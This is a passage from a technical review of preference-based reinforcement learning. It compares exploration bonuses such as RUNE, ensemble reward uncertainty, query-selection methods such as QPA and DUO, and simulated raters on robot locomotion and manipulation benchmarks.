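Adding RUNE to PEBBLE raised the average by seven points, but nearly all of that gain came from Window Open. Without that task, the average rose only from 59 to 60. PEBBLE with RUNE did much worse than PEBBLE alone on Door Lock and slightly worse on Door Unlock, where Liang and colleagues had found a gain. Adding RUNE to MRN, however, improved results on all six tasks.

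*SENIOR* also has its own way of choosing queries and its own bonus for states that resemble preferred behaviour and that the agent has rarely visited. PEBBLE with both additions averaged 86%.

The ten-task comparison in *UBP2* includes RUNE and MRN but not PEBBLE. It scores agents by their success rate averaged over all of training, so learning early raises the score. RUNE scored 60.8, and MRN, which has no exploration bonus, scored 61.6. *UBP2* scored 76.1. Its agent plans with a learned model of the environment and adds bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics (what will happen next) and the long-term value of the resulting state.

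An ablation removed these bonuses one at a time. The score was almost unchanged without the reward bonus, at 75.5, but fell to 74.3 without the value bonus and to 69.8 without the dynamics bonus. With only one bonus, the planner scored 67.7 using reward, 70.8 using dynamics and 72.5 using value. On these tasks, uncertainty about what would happen next seems to have guided exploration better than uncertainty about what the rater wanted.

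The ablation results warrant caution because they come from five runs per task, and standard errors on the harder tasks often exceeded ten points. Uncertainty about the reward also makes long-term value uncertain, so the value bonus may have had some of the same effect as the reward bonus. Every version tested in the ablation also used reward uncertainty to choose its queries.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to Preference PPO in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. At each step, their program draws a random number from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the ensemble's spread, and adds the number's absolute value to the reward. This adds about 0.8 times the spread on average, whereas RUNE starts by adding 0.05 times the spread.

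On the Walker, with 1,000 scripted answers and three runs, Preference PPO reached a best score of 719 ± 9. A new loss function that takes the spread into account raised this to 778 ± 66, and the exploration bonus then raised it to 829 ± 56. The gain from the bonus is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

Merk and colleagues had to keep the spread from collapsing. Their loss function penalises the average spread for departing from a target value, and before each round of reward training they reinitialise the model that predicts the newest answers worst. Both measures sustain the bonus but make the spread a less reliable sign of what the models have yet to learn. The target applies to steps in clips that a rater has already compared, so it can maintain disagreement even where the models have plenty of answers to learn from.

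### Disagreement left over from random starts

RUNE's bonus starts after the first feedback session, so the agent never explores with completely untrained reward models. But after a few dozen answers about one kind of movement, the models' predictions for other movements still depend largely on their random initial weights.

To some extent, this is how an ensemble is supposed to work. Differences between the models' random starting points persist where the answers haven't removed them, so they mark gaps in the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a 2025 paper on language models, reports that reward models trained in the same way on the same comparisons still disagreed. It attributes the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training, and concludes that the disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what the models had learned.

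The size of the disagreement is less reliable. By chance, three random networks can predict 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 for one movement and 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 for another. The spread of the second set is about 35 times as large, although no rater has seen either movement. Early in training, RUNE may therefore favour some unexplored behaviours over others for reasons unrelated to the task.

Comparisons also cannot resolve some of the disagreement between reward models. The absolute level of a learned reward is arbitrary, so adding a constant to all of one model's predictions changes none of its predicted choices. Suppose three models give ordinary walking −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and differ only by such constants. They make the same predictions about which walking clips the rater would prefer, but the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.24.

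Suppose the robot tries an unfamiliar jump. One model rates it 0.3 above walking, another the same as walking and the third 0.3 below, so they disagree about whether jumping is better. If the models' offsets happen to cancel these differences, all three predict a reward of 0 for the jump. RUNE would then give a bonus for walking and none for the jump.

This is a constructed worst case. Limiting predictions to between −1 and 1 bounds the offsets but doesn't remove them. Subtracting each model's average prediction before measuring the spread would remove them. The offsets also cast doubt on Liang and colleagues' expectation that the bonus will converge to zero as answers accumulate, because no number of comparisons can determine a constant that doesn't affect them.

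### When all three models are wrong together

Reward models can also agree and still be wrong. Models with the same architecture and data may extrapolate in the same way. If they do, the bonus is small where the reward is most mistaken. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found such shared errors in language models, where all members of an ensemble wrongly gave higher rewards to outputs with certain features. The paper explains that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from their training data.

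*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Choosing training examples by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. They attributed this partly to all the members coming from one pretrained language model. That cause doesn't apply to RUNE's networks, which are small and start from separate random weights, but they are still trained on the same answers, with the same architecture and procedure.

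Experiments on simulated control tasks support the same conclusion. Driss and colleagues gave each agent in a population its own reward model from an ensemble. If the models had produced substantially different estimates of what the rater wanted, the agents should have behaved differently. But in a two-dimensional navigation task, the learned rewards looked very similar and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. On other tasks, the population performed like a method that follows a single learned reward and ignores uncertainty. Driss and colleagues conclude that reward ensembles lose their diversity quickly. They didn't use RUNE's bonus in their experiment, but that bonus depends on the same diversity.

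When all three models make the same mistake, the consequences depend on whether they overestimate or underestimate the reward. If they wrongly give a high reward to pushing the drawer from the side, the agent pushes it, clips of this enter the buffer, and the rater can correct the mistake. If they wrongly predict −0.50, −0.48 and −0.52 instead, the agent gets a low reward for pushing and a bonus of less than 0.001. It then has almost no reason to push the drawer, so the rater may never see this behaviour and correct the models.

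RUNE is therefore better protected against shared overestimates than against shared underestimates. A state-entropy bonus would still reward the push for being new, even though the reward models all predicted a low reward for it. This is a reason to keep some reward for novelty after the first answers, alongside or instead of a bonus for disagreement.

Driss and colleagues also object that methods like RUNE can favour informative behaviour that is irrelevant to what the agent can currently do. For example, a robot arm that can't yet reach a drawer gains little from knowing exactly how the rater prefers it to pull the drawer.

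### The noisy television

In 2018, Burda and colleagues described a well-known way that curiosity can fail in artificial agents. If an agent gets a bonus for experiences it can't predict, it can watch a television showing random images forever without learning anything, because every image is a surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the failure as a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world that no amount of data removes.

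*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment that measured this attraction in a four-room maze. In one room, the state included an extra number that changed at random every step. An agent with a prediction-error bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as a goal-directed agent. The noise lowered the success rate of the agent with the bonus by about 11% and that of the goal-directed agent by about 8%. The agents used different algorithms, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference in time.

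In preference-based learning, the randomness can come from the rater. For example, people who can't decide between two gaits might choose each half the time. *CIG* (2026) tests a similar case with a noisy television, in which the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. A robot can likewise decide to perform a disputed gait but can't control which answer the rater gives.

With enough answers, though, RUNE should avoid this problem. The Bradley-Terry model can represent indecision by giving both gaits the same total reward, and all three reward models can learn to do so. Individual answers remain unpredictable, and the loss on each stays at log 2, or about 0.69. A bonus for failing to predict the rater would therefore never fade, but disagreement between the models does, because they all come to predict that the rater is equally likely to choose either gait.

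In practice, there may be too few human answers for this argument to hold. A network can memorise a few contradictory answers instead of averaging them, and networks with different starting weights may memorise them differently. Their predictions for similar movements could then stay far apart, and the disputed gait would keep its bonus.

Random answers can also produce false agreement between reward models, because the models are trained on the same answers. Suppose the rater is indifferent between the gaits and compares them ten times. The chance that one gait wins at least seven times is about one in three. If it wins exactly seven, three models that fit the answers well will all give it 0.85 more total reward than the other, which corresponds to a 70% chance of being chosen.

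Training each model on its own random resample of the answers would reveal some of this uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists such resampling as an optional addition to ensembles of language reward models. It also describes models that predict a variance as well as a mean, so they can represent the rater's inconsistency separately from a lack of data.

The shrinking β limits the damage. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that bonuses which mix the two kinds of uncertainty may never fade, and that a lasting bonus can bias the final policy. Even at RUNE's slowest decay rate, β falls to about 0.000002 after a million steps, so disagreement can't hold the agent indefinitely. But the agent may still have spent much of its early experience, and some of the rater's limited time, on behaviour nobody could rank.

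### RUNE with unreliable answers

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RUNE and PEBBLE with scripted raters that sometimes gave wrong answers. They used three locomotion tasks, four error rates from 10% to 40%, and eight rules for deciding which answers to reverse, with five runs per setting. They say RUNE tended to be the most stable of four methods on the Cheetah running task.

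RUNE had a higher average than PEBBLE in 19 of 32 settings on the Cheetah, 21 of 32 on the Walker and 11 of 32 on the Quadruped, or 51 of 96 altogether. The variation between runs was often larger than the difference between the methods. The gains that Liang and colleagues found on robot-arm tasks with perfect answers did not carry over consistently to locomotion tasks with imperfect answers.

The kind of error may matter. RUNE did better in 8 of 12 settings when the script reversed answers at random, but in only 4 of 12 when the script reversed answers to the pairs that the reward model rated most nearly equal. This roughly fits the idea that errors concentrated in uncertain areas make exploration there less useful. But the counts are small, and the models in an ensemble can agree that two clips are nearly equal, so the reversed pairs aren't necessarily the ones on which the models disagree.

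Random reversals spread errors over all behaviour, so no particular movement corresponds to the television. The rule that reversed answers about clips with very different motor torques is a closer match, because it ties the errors to a feature of the movement. RUNE had the higher average in 7 of the 12 settings that used this rule: all four on the Walker, three on the Cheetah and none on the Quadruped. These scores don't show whether the agent was drawn to the movements that the script misjudged. Testing that would require measuring how much time the agent spends on them, as the maze experiment did for its noisy room.

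## From stored experience to the rater's screen

Intrinsic rewards affect which movements the agent records, but a rater sees only some of them. In PEBBLE's smallest-budget runs on the Walker, Lee and colleagues allowed 400 queries over ten sessions. Each query compared two 50-step clips, so the rater could see at most 40,000 steps. The robot had taken about 190,000 steps by the last session, and a selection rule determined which of them, at most about a fifth, could reach the rater.

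### From visits to candidate pairs

The policy's visitation distribution, or how often it reaches each state and action, determines which movements are common, rare or missing in the stored experience. The query buffer holds the part of that experience from which the program may draw clips, for example the most recent episodes. The program cuts clips from this buffer at random and pairs them to form a pool of candidates. It usually ranks the pairs by how uncertain the reward models are about which clip the rater will prefer, then shows the rater the top-ranked pairs.

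The ranking can only choose from the pairs in the random pool. Suppose the buffer holds 100 of the Quadruped's episodes, cut into 2,000 clips, and one clip shows the robot taking a step. The clips make about two million possible pairs. If the program draws 200 pairs at random and shows them all, the rater has about an 18% chance of seeing the step. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several raters whose preferences conflict, includes a test with a candidate pool ten times as large as the number of queries. A pool of that relative size, here 2,000 pairs, would contain the step about 86% of the time, and a good ranking could then select it for the rater. *UBP2* ranks candidate pairs across the whole replay buffer to reduce the chance of missing an informative comparison.

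### Four kinds of selection rule

B-Pref compares four kinds of rule:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs at random from the query buffer.
- Uncertainty-based sampling draws a random pool and keeps the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict. It measures this either by disagreement, the variance of an ensemble's predicted preference probabilities, or by the entropy of a single model's prediction.
- Coverage-based sampling keeps pairs that are spread out over the pool. It joins the states of both clips into one long list of numbers, then picks pairs one by one so that no candidate is far from its nearest chosen pair.
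- Hybrid sampling keeps the most uncertain pairs in the pool and then picks a well-spread subset of them.

The entropy here describes one predicted answer, whereas state entropy describes where the robot has been. If p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

It is largest, at log 2, when p is one half.

Entropy and disagreement can rank pairs differently. Suppose three reward models all predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer one of two equally good gaits to the other. For an unfamiliar jump against an ordinary walk, they predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the rater will prefer the jump. Both pairs score log 2 if the program uses the entropy of the second model's prediction. The disagreement is 0 for the gaits and 0.11 for the jump, so ranking by disagreement puts the jump first. The rater's answer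 on that pair would show which models are wrong.

The constant offsets that can distort RUNE's bonus also don't affect disagreement about a pair, because an offset adds the same amount to both clips and cancels out.

Lee and colleagues compared the rules in B-Pref by running PEBBLE on the Quadruped's walking task, with ten runs each and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy did best, even though they led to more ties. Coverage-based rules did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. Adding coverage to an uncertainty measure did worse than using uncertainty alone.

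B-Pref's coverage measure may be part of the reason. For the Quadruped, it turns each pair of 50-step clips into a list of more than 5,000 numbers and compares lists by Euclidean distance, as in PEBBLE's pretraining. Differences in joint speed can again outweigh differences in posture. Swapping the two clips also changes the list, even though the pair is the same.

The advantage of uncertainty-based sampling depends on the task. In tests of PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues found that it brought no extra gain on Walker and Cheetah and made little difference on two simple robot-arm tasks, but generally helped on the harder ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that uncertainty-based criteria often seem to beat random selection. In *LEMUR*, choosing clips by entropy brought only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour in each query mattered more than which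 clips the rater saw.

All these rules substitute for a measure that nobody can compute in practice. Lee and colleagues explain that the program would ideally pick the queries that most improve the agent once it has trained on the resulting reward. That would require averaging over everything the updated policy might do. Uncertainty-based rules instead select queries whose answers are likely to change the reward model, but even a large change may make little difference to the agent.

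### How long pretraining stays visible

The size of the query buffer determines how long the rater keeps seeing clips from pretraining. B-Pref describes the buffer as storing all experience. However, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which builds on B-Pref's code, lists a size of 100 episodes for PEBBLE. Once the buffer is full, each new episode replaces the oldest.

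Suppose pretraining lasts ten episodes of 1,000 steps, the first session follows immediately, and later sessions come every 20 episodes, as in PEBBLE's locomotion experiments. With uniform sampling, the expected share of clips from pretraining is:

| Session | Episodes so far | 100-episode buffer | Ten-episode buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 20% | 0% |
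| 4 | 70 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 90 | 11% | 0% |
| 6 to 10 | 110 to 190 | 0% | 0% |

Over ten sessions of equal size, about 18% of the clips drawn from the larger buffer come from pretraining, although pretraining makes up only about 5% of the experience collected by the tenth session. About 24% of the queries include at least one pretraining clip. On B-Pref's Quadruped schedule, with 30 episodes between sessions, 100%, 25%, 14% and 10% of the clips in the first four sessions come from pretraining and none do afterwards, which is about 15% overall.

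Pretraining also keeps influencing the reward model after its clips have left the buffer, because the model trains on all the answers collected so far. After five sessions with the larger buffer, about 36% of the clips judged in those answers come from pretraining.

Ranking by uncertainty could raise or lower these shares. If the reward models all clearly prefer walking to floundering, a pair with one clip of each will rank low. But two equally bad clips of floundering can have a predicted probability near one half, so ranking by entropy could keep selecting such pairs as long as they stay in the buffer.

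With a ten-episode buffer, 10% of the clips come from pretraining, all of them in the first session. Half of the later behaviour can also never be shown to raters, because the robot completes 20 episodes between sessions and the buffer keeps only the last ten.

### Queries about behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu and colleagues argue that a long buffer wastes the rater's answers because the queries concern behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce. They call this query-policy misalignment. Suppose the Quadruped has learned to stand and is now trying to step forward. Comparing two ways of lying on its back may correct a large error in the reward model, but it does little to help the robot take a step. The problem comes from the stored experience that makes PEBBLE efficient, so on-policy methods avoid it.

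Hu and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a point moving on a flat square. The point starts at (1, 1) and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the shortest route takes nine steps. A scripted rater judges by the distance to the goal and answers only eight queries, one per session. Each query compares two segments of five steps. Every version of the program picks the first query at random, then chooses the other seven by uniform sampling, by disagreement or from the agent's most recent behaviour.

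Hu and colleagues plotted several of these queries against the places the current policy was visiting. Segments chosen by uniform sampling or by disagreement typically lay outside that region. The agent whose queries came from recent behaviour learned considerably better.

Hu and colleagues also examined the Walker's walking and running tasks and the Cheetah's running task, since eight queries in a purpose-built task are only an illustration. For each queried segment, they computed the log-likelihood of its actions under the current policy. PEBBLE's queries had low likelihoods. Drawing queries from recent behaviour, with no other change to PEBBLE, substantially raised the likelihoods and greatly improved the scores.

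The likelihoods measure misalignment imperfectly because they depend on the actions in a segment but not on whether the policy would ever reach the segment's first state. An old clip of the robot kicking on its back can have a high likelihood if the policy would still kick in that position, even if the robot no longer falls over. The improvement in scores doesn't depend on this measure.

### QPA and its results

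Hu and colleagues' remedy is query-policy alignment (QPA). It draws queries at random from the last ten episodes, so it needs only one reward model. It also uses hybrid replay, in which half of the steps in each training batch come from the whole replay buffer and half from the recent episodes. This trains the critic more often on behaviour the rater has just judged. Once the feedback ends, QPA returns to ordinary uniform replay.

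QPA also cuts each answered query into 20 pairs of shorter snippets and assigns the original answer to every pair. This is a stronger version of the data augmentation in *SURF*. Like PEBBLE, QPA starts with entropy pretraining, which lasts 9,000 steps in QPA.

The table shows final results with a perfect scripted rater, as means and standard deviations over five runs. The first six rows are episode returns and the last three are success percentages:

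| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | *SURF* | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
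| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 |

QPA has the highest average on all nine tasks and also led in six further comparisons with other budgets. The evidence is much stronger for locomotion than for the robot arm, where QPA beats PEBBLE by five to seven points and the standard deviations reach about 40. Hu and colleagues also used longer buffers for the arm, with 60 episodes for Door Open and 30 for the other two tasks.

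PEBBLE uses neither hybrid replay nor snippets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of recent queries. In an ablation, Hu and colleagues found that recent queries helped on their own and that combining them with hybrid replay was essential to QPA's success. They also collected 100 answers on the Cheetah's running task from two people on the team, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE.

The clearest evidence against using old clips in queries comes from Hu and colleagues, who changed only the source of some of QPA's queries. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer. They conclude that searching old experience for high-reward behaviour finds it only by chance and uses up answers that could have improved the current policy.

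Two features of this test favour recent clips. It drew the old clips at random, so it doesn't show how old clips would do if a ranking picked the most useful ones. It also kept hybrid replay, which trains the agent more on recent episodes and so makes an accurate reward for older ones less valuable. Hybrid replay can't explain the whole advantage of recent clips, because recent queries also improved PEBBLE, which trains uniformly on its whole buffer.

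Limiting the buffer to more recent episodes isn't always better. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 episodes. On the Quadruped's running task, 50 episodes brought no improvement, but 5 episodes were not reliably better than 10. They suggest that clips from a very short buffer resemble each other, which makes the comparisons less informative.

### Accurate where the agent already goes

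Hu and colleagues support their approach with an error bound. Let ε be the largest average error of the learned reward over the current policy's visits, and let α be the largest average error of the critic's return estimates under that learned reward. Averaged over the same visits, the critic's error about the true return is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The first term adds up the reward errors at all later steps: ε + γε + γ²ε and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can become an error of 1 in the return. Recent queries are meant to reduce ε, and hybrid replay is meant to reduce α. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the formula.

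The proof assumes that the average error one step later is taken over the same distribution of visits. This assumption holds exactly for a robot in a steady gait but not for one that is still getting up. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition for their method and don't claim that it is tight.

A larger limitation is that the bound concerns only the value of the policy's current behaviour. To improve, the agent must also judge actions that the policy rarely takes. Suppose a robot arm always pushes against a closed drawer. If the reward model scores pushing correctly and the critic is accurate, the bound is close to zero, even if the predicted reward for pulling is badly wrong. The agent could therefore keep pushing despite the low bound.

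### What old clips can still add

An old clip can correct the reward model's mistake about a movement the agent no longer makes. If the model wrongly gives a low reward to a movement from pretraining, the agent avoids it, and the movement disappears from a ten-episode buffer by the second session. A 100-episode buffer keeps it available for longer. Old clips are less necessary for correcting overestimates, because the agent keeps repeating overvalued behaviour.

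Old clips also let raters compare early behaviour with late behaviour. If raters compare early clips only with each other and late clips only with each other, their answers don't directly show which stage is better. Adding a constant to every reward in the late clips would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. On the schedule above, queries drawn from a ten-episode buffer never pair clips from different sessions. With a 100-episode buffer, about 44% of the queries in the second session compare a pretraining clip with a later one.

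The reward model is a single network, so what it learns about posture in one stage carries over to another. Ten recent episodes can also include both falls and successful steps. But a wrong reward for old behaviour can still do harm, because half of QPA's training steps come from the whole relabelled buffer. In Hu and colleagues' locomotion tests, any such benefits of old clips evidently did not make up for the queries used on them.

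Other methods select relevant behaviour without requiring it to be recent. *OPRIDE* (2026) learns from a fixed dataset, so it has no new behaviour to favour. It warns that choosing queries by disagreement can refine the reward where it doesn't matter to the optimal policy, and instead chooses queries for what they reveal about that policy. If a robot still spends most of its time on its back, clips of it lying down are relevant to its current policy, but a clip of a lucky step from pretraining reveals more about how it should eventually move.

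*UBP2* also searches the whole replay buffer, but its score combines the predicted preference for a clip with uncertainty about its reward. It can therefore skip old behaviour that is uncertain but unpromising. A good clip could still be ranked too low if its predicted reward is mistakenly low.

### DUO: relevant, uncertain and varied queries

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, combine an interest in the current policy with uncertainty and diversity. Their method searches all stored episodes and favours those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For an episode τ with T steps, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions under the current policy π:

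$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The program subtracts the average score of the stored episodes from each episode's score, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. It then selects episodes with probability proportional to the result. For example, five episodes with scores of −900, −800, −700, −500 and −100 have an average of −600. The program ignores the first three and selects the last two with probabilities of one sixth and five sixths. If the robot returns to a gait it used 50 episodes ago, clips of that gait become eligible again, whereas QPA would already have discarded them.

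The program then cuts segments from the selected episodes, pairs them at random and drops every pair on which all the reward models favour the same clip. If three models put the probability that a person would prefer the first clip at 60%, 80% and 95%, the pair is dropped despite the spread. The program ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. Feng and colleagues chose this measure partly because it suits small ensembles. They avoid entropy because it is also high for pairs that a person would find hard to judge, however much the models have learned.

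The last step removes near-duplicates. The program describes each pair by the differences between the two clips' predicted rewards at each timestep, groups similar pairs and sends the rater one pair from each group. Feng and colleagues avoid comparing the states directly because many different movements can be equally bad, and spreading queries over states may mean asking the rater about all of them. This could also help explain why coverage did so poorly in B-Pref. But their alternative depends on the reward model being roughly right. If the model still predicts similar rewards for a step and a stumble, the filter may discard one of them as redundant.

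Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, MRN and QPA on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. DUO did best on most tasks, including Quadruped walking with 1,000 queries. QPA was slightly better on the Cheetah. On Door Open, all the methods reached a similar final level, but DUO learned faster and needed only about 2,760 queries. QPA was also slightly ahead on the Quadruped when a scripted rater sometimes gave wrong answers.

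Filtering out duplicates also makes the feedback budget last longer, so DUO can query later behaviour after the other methods have stopped. To check whether this explained DUO's lead on the Quadruped, Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similarly long schedule. All of them improved, but DUO still came first. Performance therefore depends on both how queries are spread over training and which clips the program picks in each session.

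In an ablation, each of DUO's three criteria contributed to its performance. In a user study comparing DUO with PEBBLE, one person who already knew the task gave each method 150 answers to teach the Quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. With only one user and one trained robot per method, chance could have strongly affected the result.

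### Recent behaviour can still be exploratory

Querying recent clips is compatible with broad exploration, because an exploring agent produces varied recent clips. Hu and colleagues object to exploration by the query rule, but not by the agent. They found that QPA performed worse without SAC's bonus for random actions. That bonus doesn't encourage the agent to seek new states or uncertain rewards, so the result only indirectly supports combining QPA with state entropy or RUNE.

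A short buffer changes when exploration is useful. Pretraining supplies clips for five sessions with the 100-episode buffer in the earlier calculation, but for only one with a ten-episode buffer. After that, the rater sees behaviour outside the agent's usual range only if the agent keeps exploring. Querying recent experience therefore reduces pretraining's direct influence on what the rater sees and increases the influence of a bonus that continues during task training, unless the bonus fades as quickly as RUNE's does at its fastest decay rate.

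This suggests an experiment that tests two buffer sizes, each with and without a continuing exploration bonus. If the bonus helps mainly by keeping the rater's clips varied, it should help more with the smaller buffer, where old clips can't provide that variety. If it helps by giving the agent better training data, the gain may be similar with both buffers.

Theoretical work also treats exploration and selection as complementary. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use randomness to explore. A refined version of their algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs, then chooses which to show using optimal experimental design, a statistical method for selecting the most informative measurements. They prove limits on regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, and on how far the final policy falls short of the best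 one. The proofs assume access to a reliable reinforcement learning solver, which a robot learning from a few hundred answers may not have.

*PrefO2O* mixes familiar and unfamiliar behaviour in each batch, in proportions that change over training. It classifies every pair in the replay buffer by how accurately a model can reconstruct it, treating a large error as a sign that the pair lies outside the familiar distribution. An extra term favours variety among the unfamiliar pairs.

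## What raters can tell apart

After a selection rule picks two clips, a rater has to decide which is better. Neither state entropy nor disagreement depends on what the rater can see.

To answer well, a rater has to notice a difference between the clips and know which clip is better because of it. A rater may end up guessing when two gaits look very different but are equally good, or when two strides look identical although a script measures one as slightly faster.

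### Informative pairs and answerable pairs

Uncertainty-based selection looks for pairs near the decision boundary, where the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is close to one half. If the rater answers correctly, no other comparison carries more information. If the rater is often wrong, an easier pair can be worth more. The table gives the average information in an answer about which clip is really better, assuming that the prediction is well calibrated:

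| Predicted chance for the likelier clip | Rater's accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 bit |
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 99% | 0.41 bits |

A boundary pair is worth more than the easy pair in the last row only if the rater answers it correctly at least 86% of the time.

A prediction may be near one half because the reward model hasn't learned about the behaviour, or because the clips really are about equally good. Early in training, the model may be unable to tell a step from a fall, though almost anyone watching could. Once it has learned the obvious differences, the pairs still predicted near one half tend to be pairs of about equally good clips. So the conflict between choosing informative pairs and choosing answerable ones should get worse as training goes on.

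*S-EPOA* proves that reward models disagree more about pairs of clips whose total rewards are closer. The proof assumes that each model estimates a clip's total reward as the true total plus a random error, with the same standard deviation for every clip. With a standard deviation of 2, the paper's approximation gives a disagreement of 0.127 for two equally good clips and 0.024 for clips whose totals differ by 6, so ranking by disagreement would put the equal pair first.

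The assumption of equal errors is doubtful when the agent explores, because reward models should make larger errors about behaviour the rater has never judged. If the standard deviation is 10 for two unfamiliar clips whose totals differ by 6, the same approximation gives 0.199, more than for the equal pair of familiar clips. A person can therefore find it easy to judge unfamiliar behaviour that the reward models are uncertain about. Exploration could ease the conflict by supplying such pairs, if the new movements differ in ways that matter to the rater, not just in joint speeds.

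### B-Pref's simulated raters

To study imperfect answers without hiring people, Lee and colleagues gave B-Pref a perfect scripted rater and five flawed ones. For pairs that the rater neither skips nor calls a tie, B-Pref uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each segment's summed reward with a weighted total:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

Here r is the true reward and H is the number of steps in a segment. The parameter β controls how consistently the rater picks the better segment, and γ how much weight early steps get. Each flawed rater departs from the perfect one in a single way:

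| Rater | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the larger total | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probability | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses the correct answer in 10% of queries | ε = 0.1 |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Rejects the query if both totals are below a threshold | 10% of the average |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | 10% of the average |

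(The appendix lists ε = 0 for the mistaken rater, presumably a misprint, since that rater would be perfect.)

The noisy rater errs mainly on pairs with close totals, including most pairs of helpless robots, whose totals are all near zero. The mistaken rater is as likely to prefer a fall to a good stride as to confuse two similar strides. The short-sighted rater gives more than half of the weight to the last seven steps of a 50-step clip, so a stumble at the end can outweigh a good start.

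Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with these raters on two locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods used pretraining and chose queries by disagreement. They did fairly well with the oracle and the raters that skipped queries or declared ties, but often did badly with the mistaken and noisy raters. Softening every answer to 95% or 5% confidence made little difference when PEBBLE learned from the mistaken rater on the Walker.

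On the Quadruped, ties and skips worked better than perfect answers. Part of the reason may be that the oracle's labels ignore how much better one clip is. Clips earning 10.00 and 10.01 give the reward model the same target as clips earning 10 and 40, and the loss keeps falling as the model moves its two predictions apart. A tie sets the target to one half. If the model had given one clip a 90% chance of being preferred, the loss on a tie would fall from 1.20 to 0.69 as its predicted totals became equal.

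Ties also help explain why uncertainty-based selection did best on the Quadruped even though it led the Equal rater to declare more of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries are still informative for the reward model. A tie is a correct and useful answer when the model had predicted a clear winner. But a person who guesses instead of declaring a tie may give the model the wrong winner, so the result doesn't show that close pairs are harmless with every kind of rater.

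### When the rater skips

A rater who skips queries also filters the behaviour that the reward model learns from. Suppose 90% of the clips show a robot lying helplessly, the rest show something better, and the program pairs clips at random. In 81% of the pairs, both clips are helpless. If the rater skips these pairs, the share of better clips rises from 10% to 53% in the remaining queries. The reward model then gets no direct comparison between two helpless clips, even if one robot has begun to roll over. B-Pref's pseudocode fixes the number of queries in a session and does not replace skipped ones.

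When raters skip comparisons, they can therefore undo some of the benefit of exploration. The agent may have visited hundreds of new states on the floor, but a rater who wants to see walking may reject them all as irrelevant.

Lee and colleagues' Skip rater is more patient than that, because its threshold follows the agent's performance. For 50-step clips in 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is

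$$\delta = \frac{50}{1000} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

where R_avg is the current policy's average return. A robot that averages 400 per episode has a threshold of 2 per clip. If the robot averages only 30 after pretraining, the threshold is 0.15, so the rater will compare many clips in which hardly anything good happens. A person with a fixed idea of the task might skip far more of the first session, which is also the session on which pretraining has the most influence.

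### PB²: several agents, one reward model

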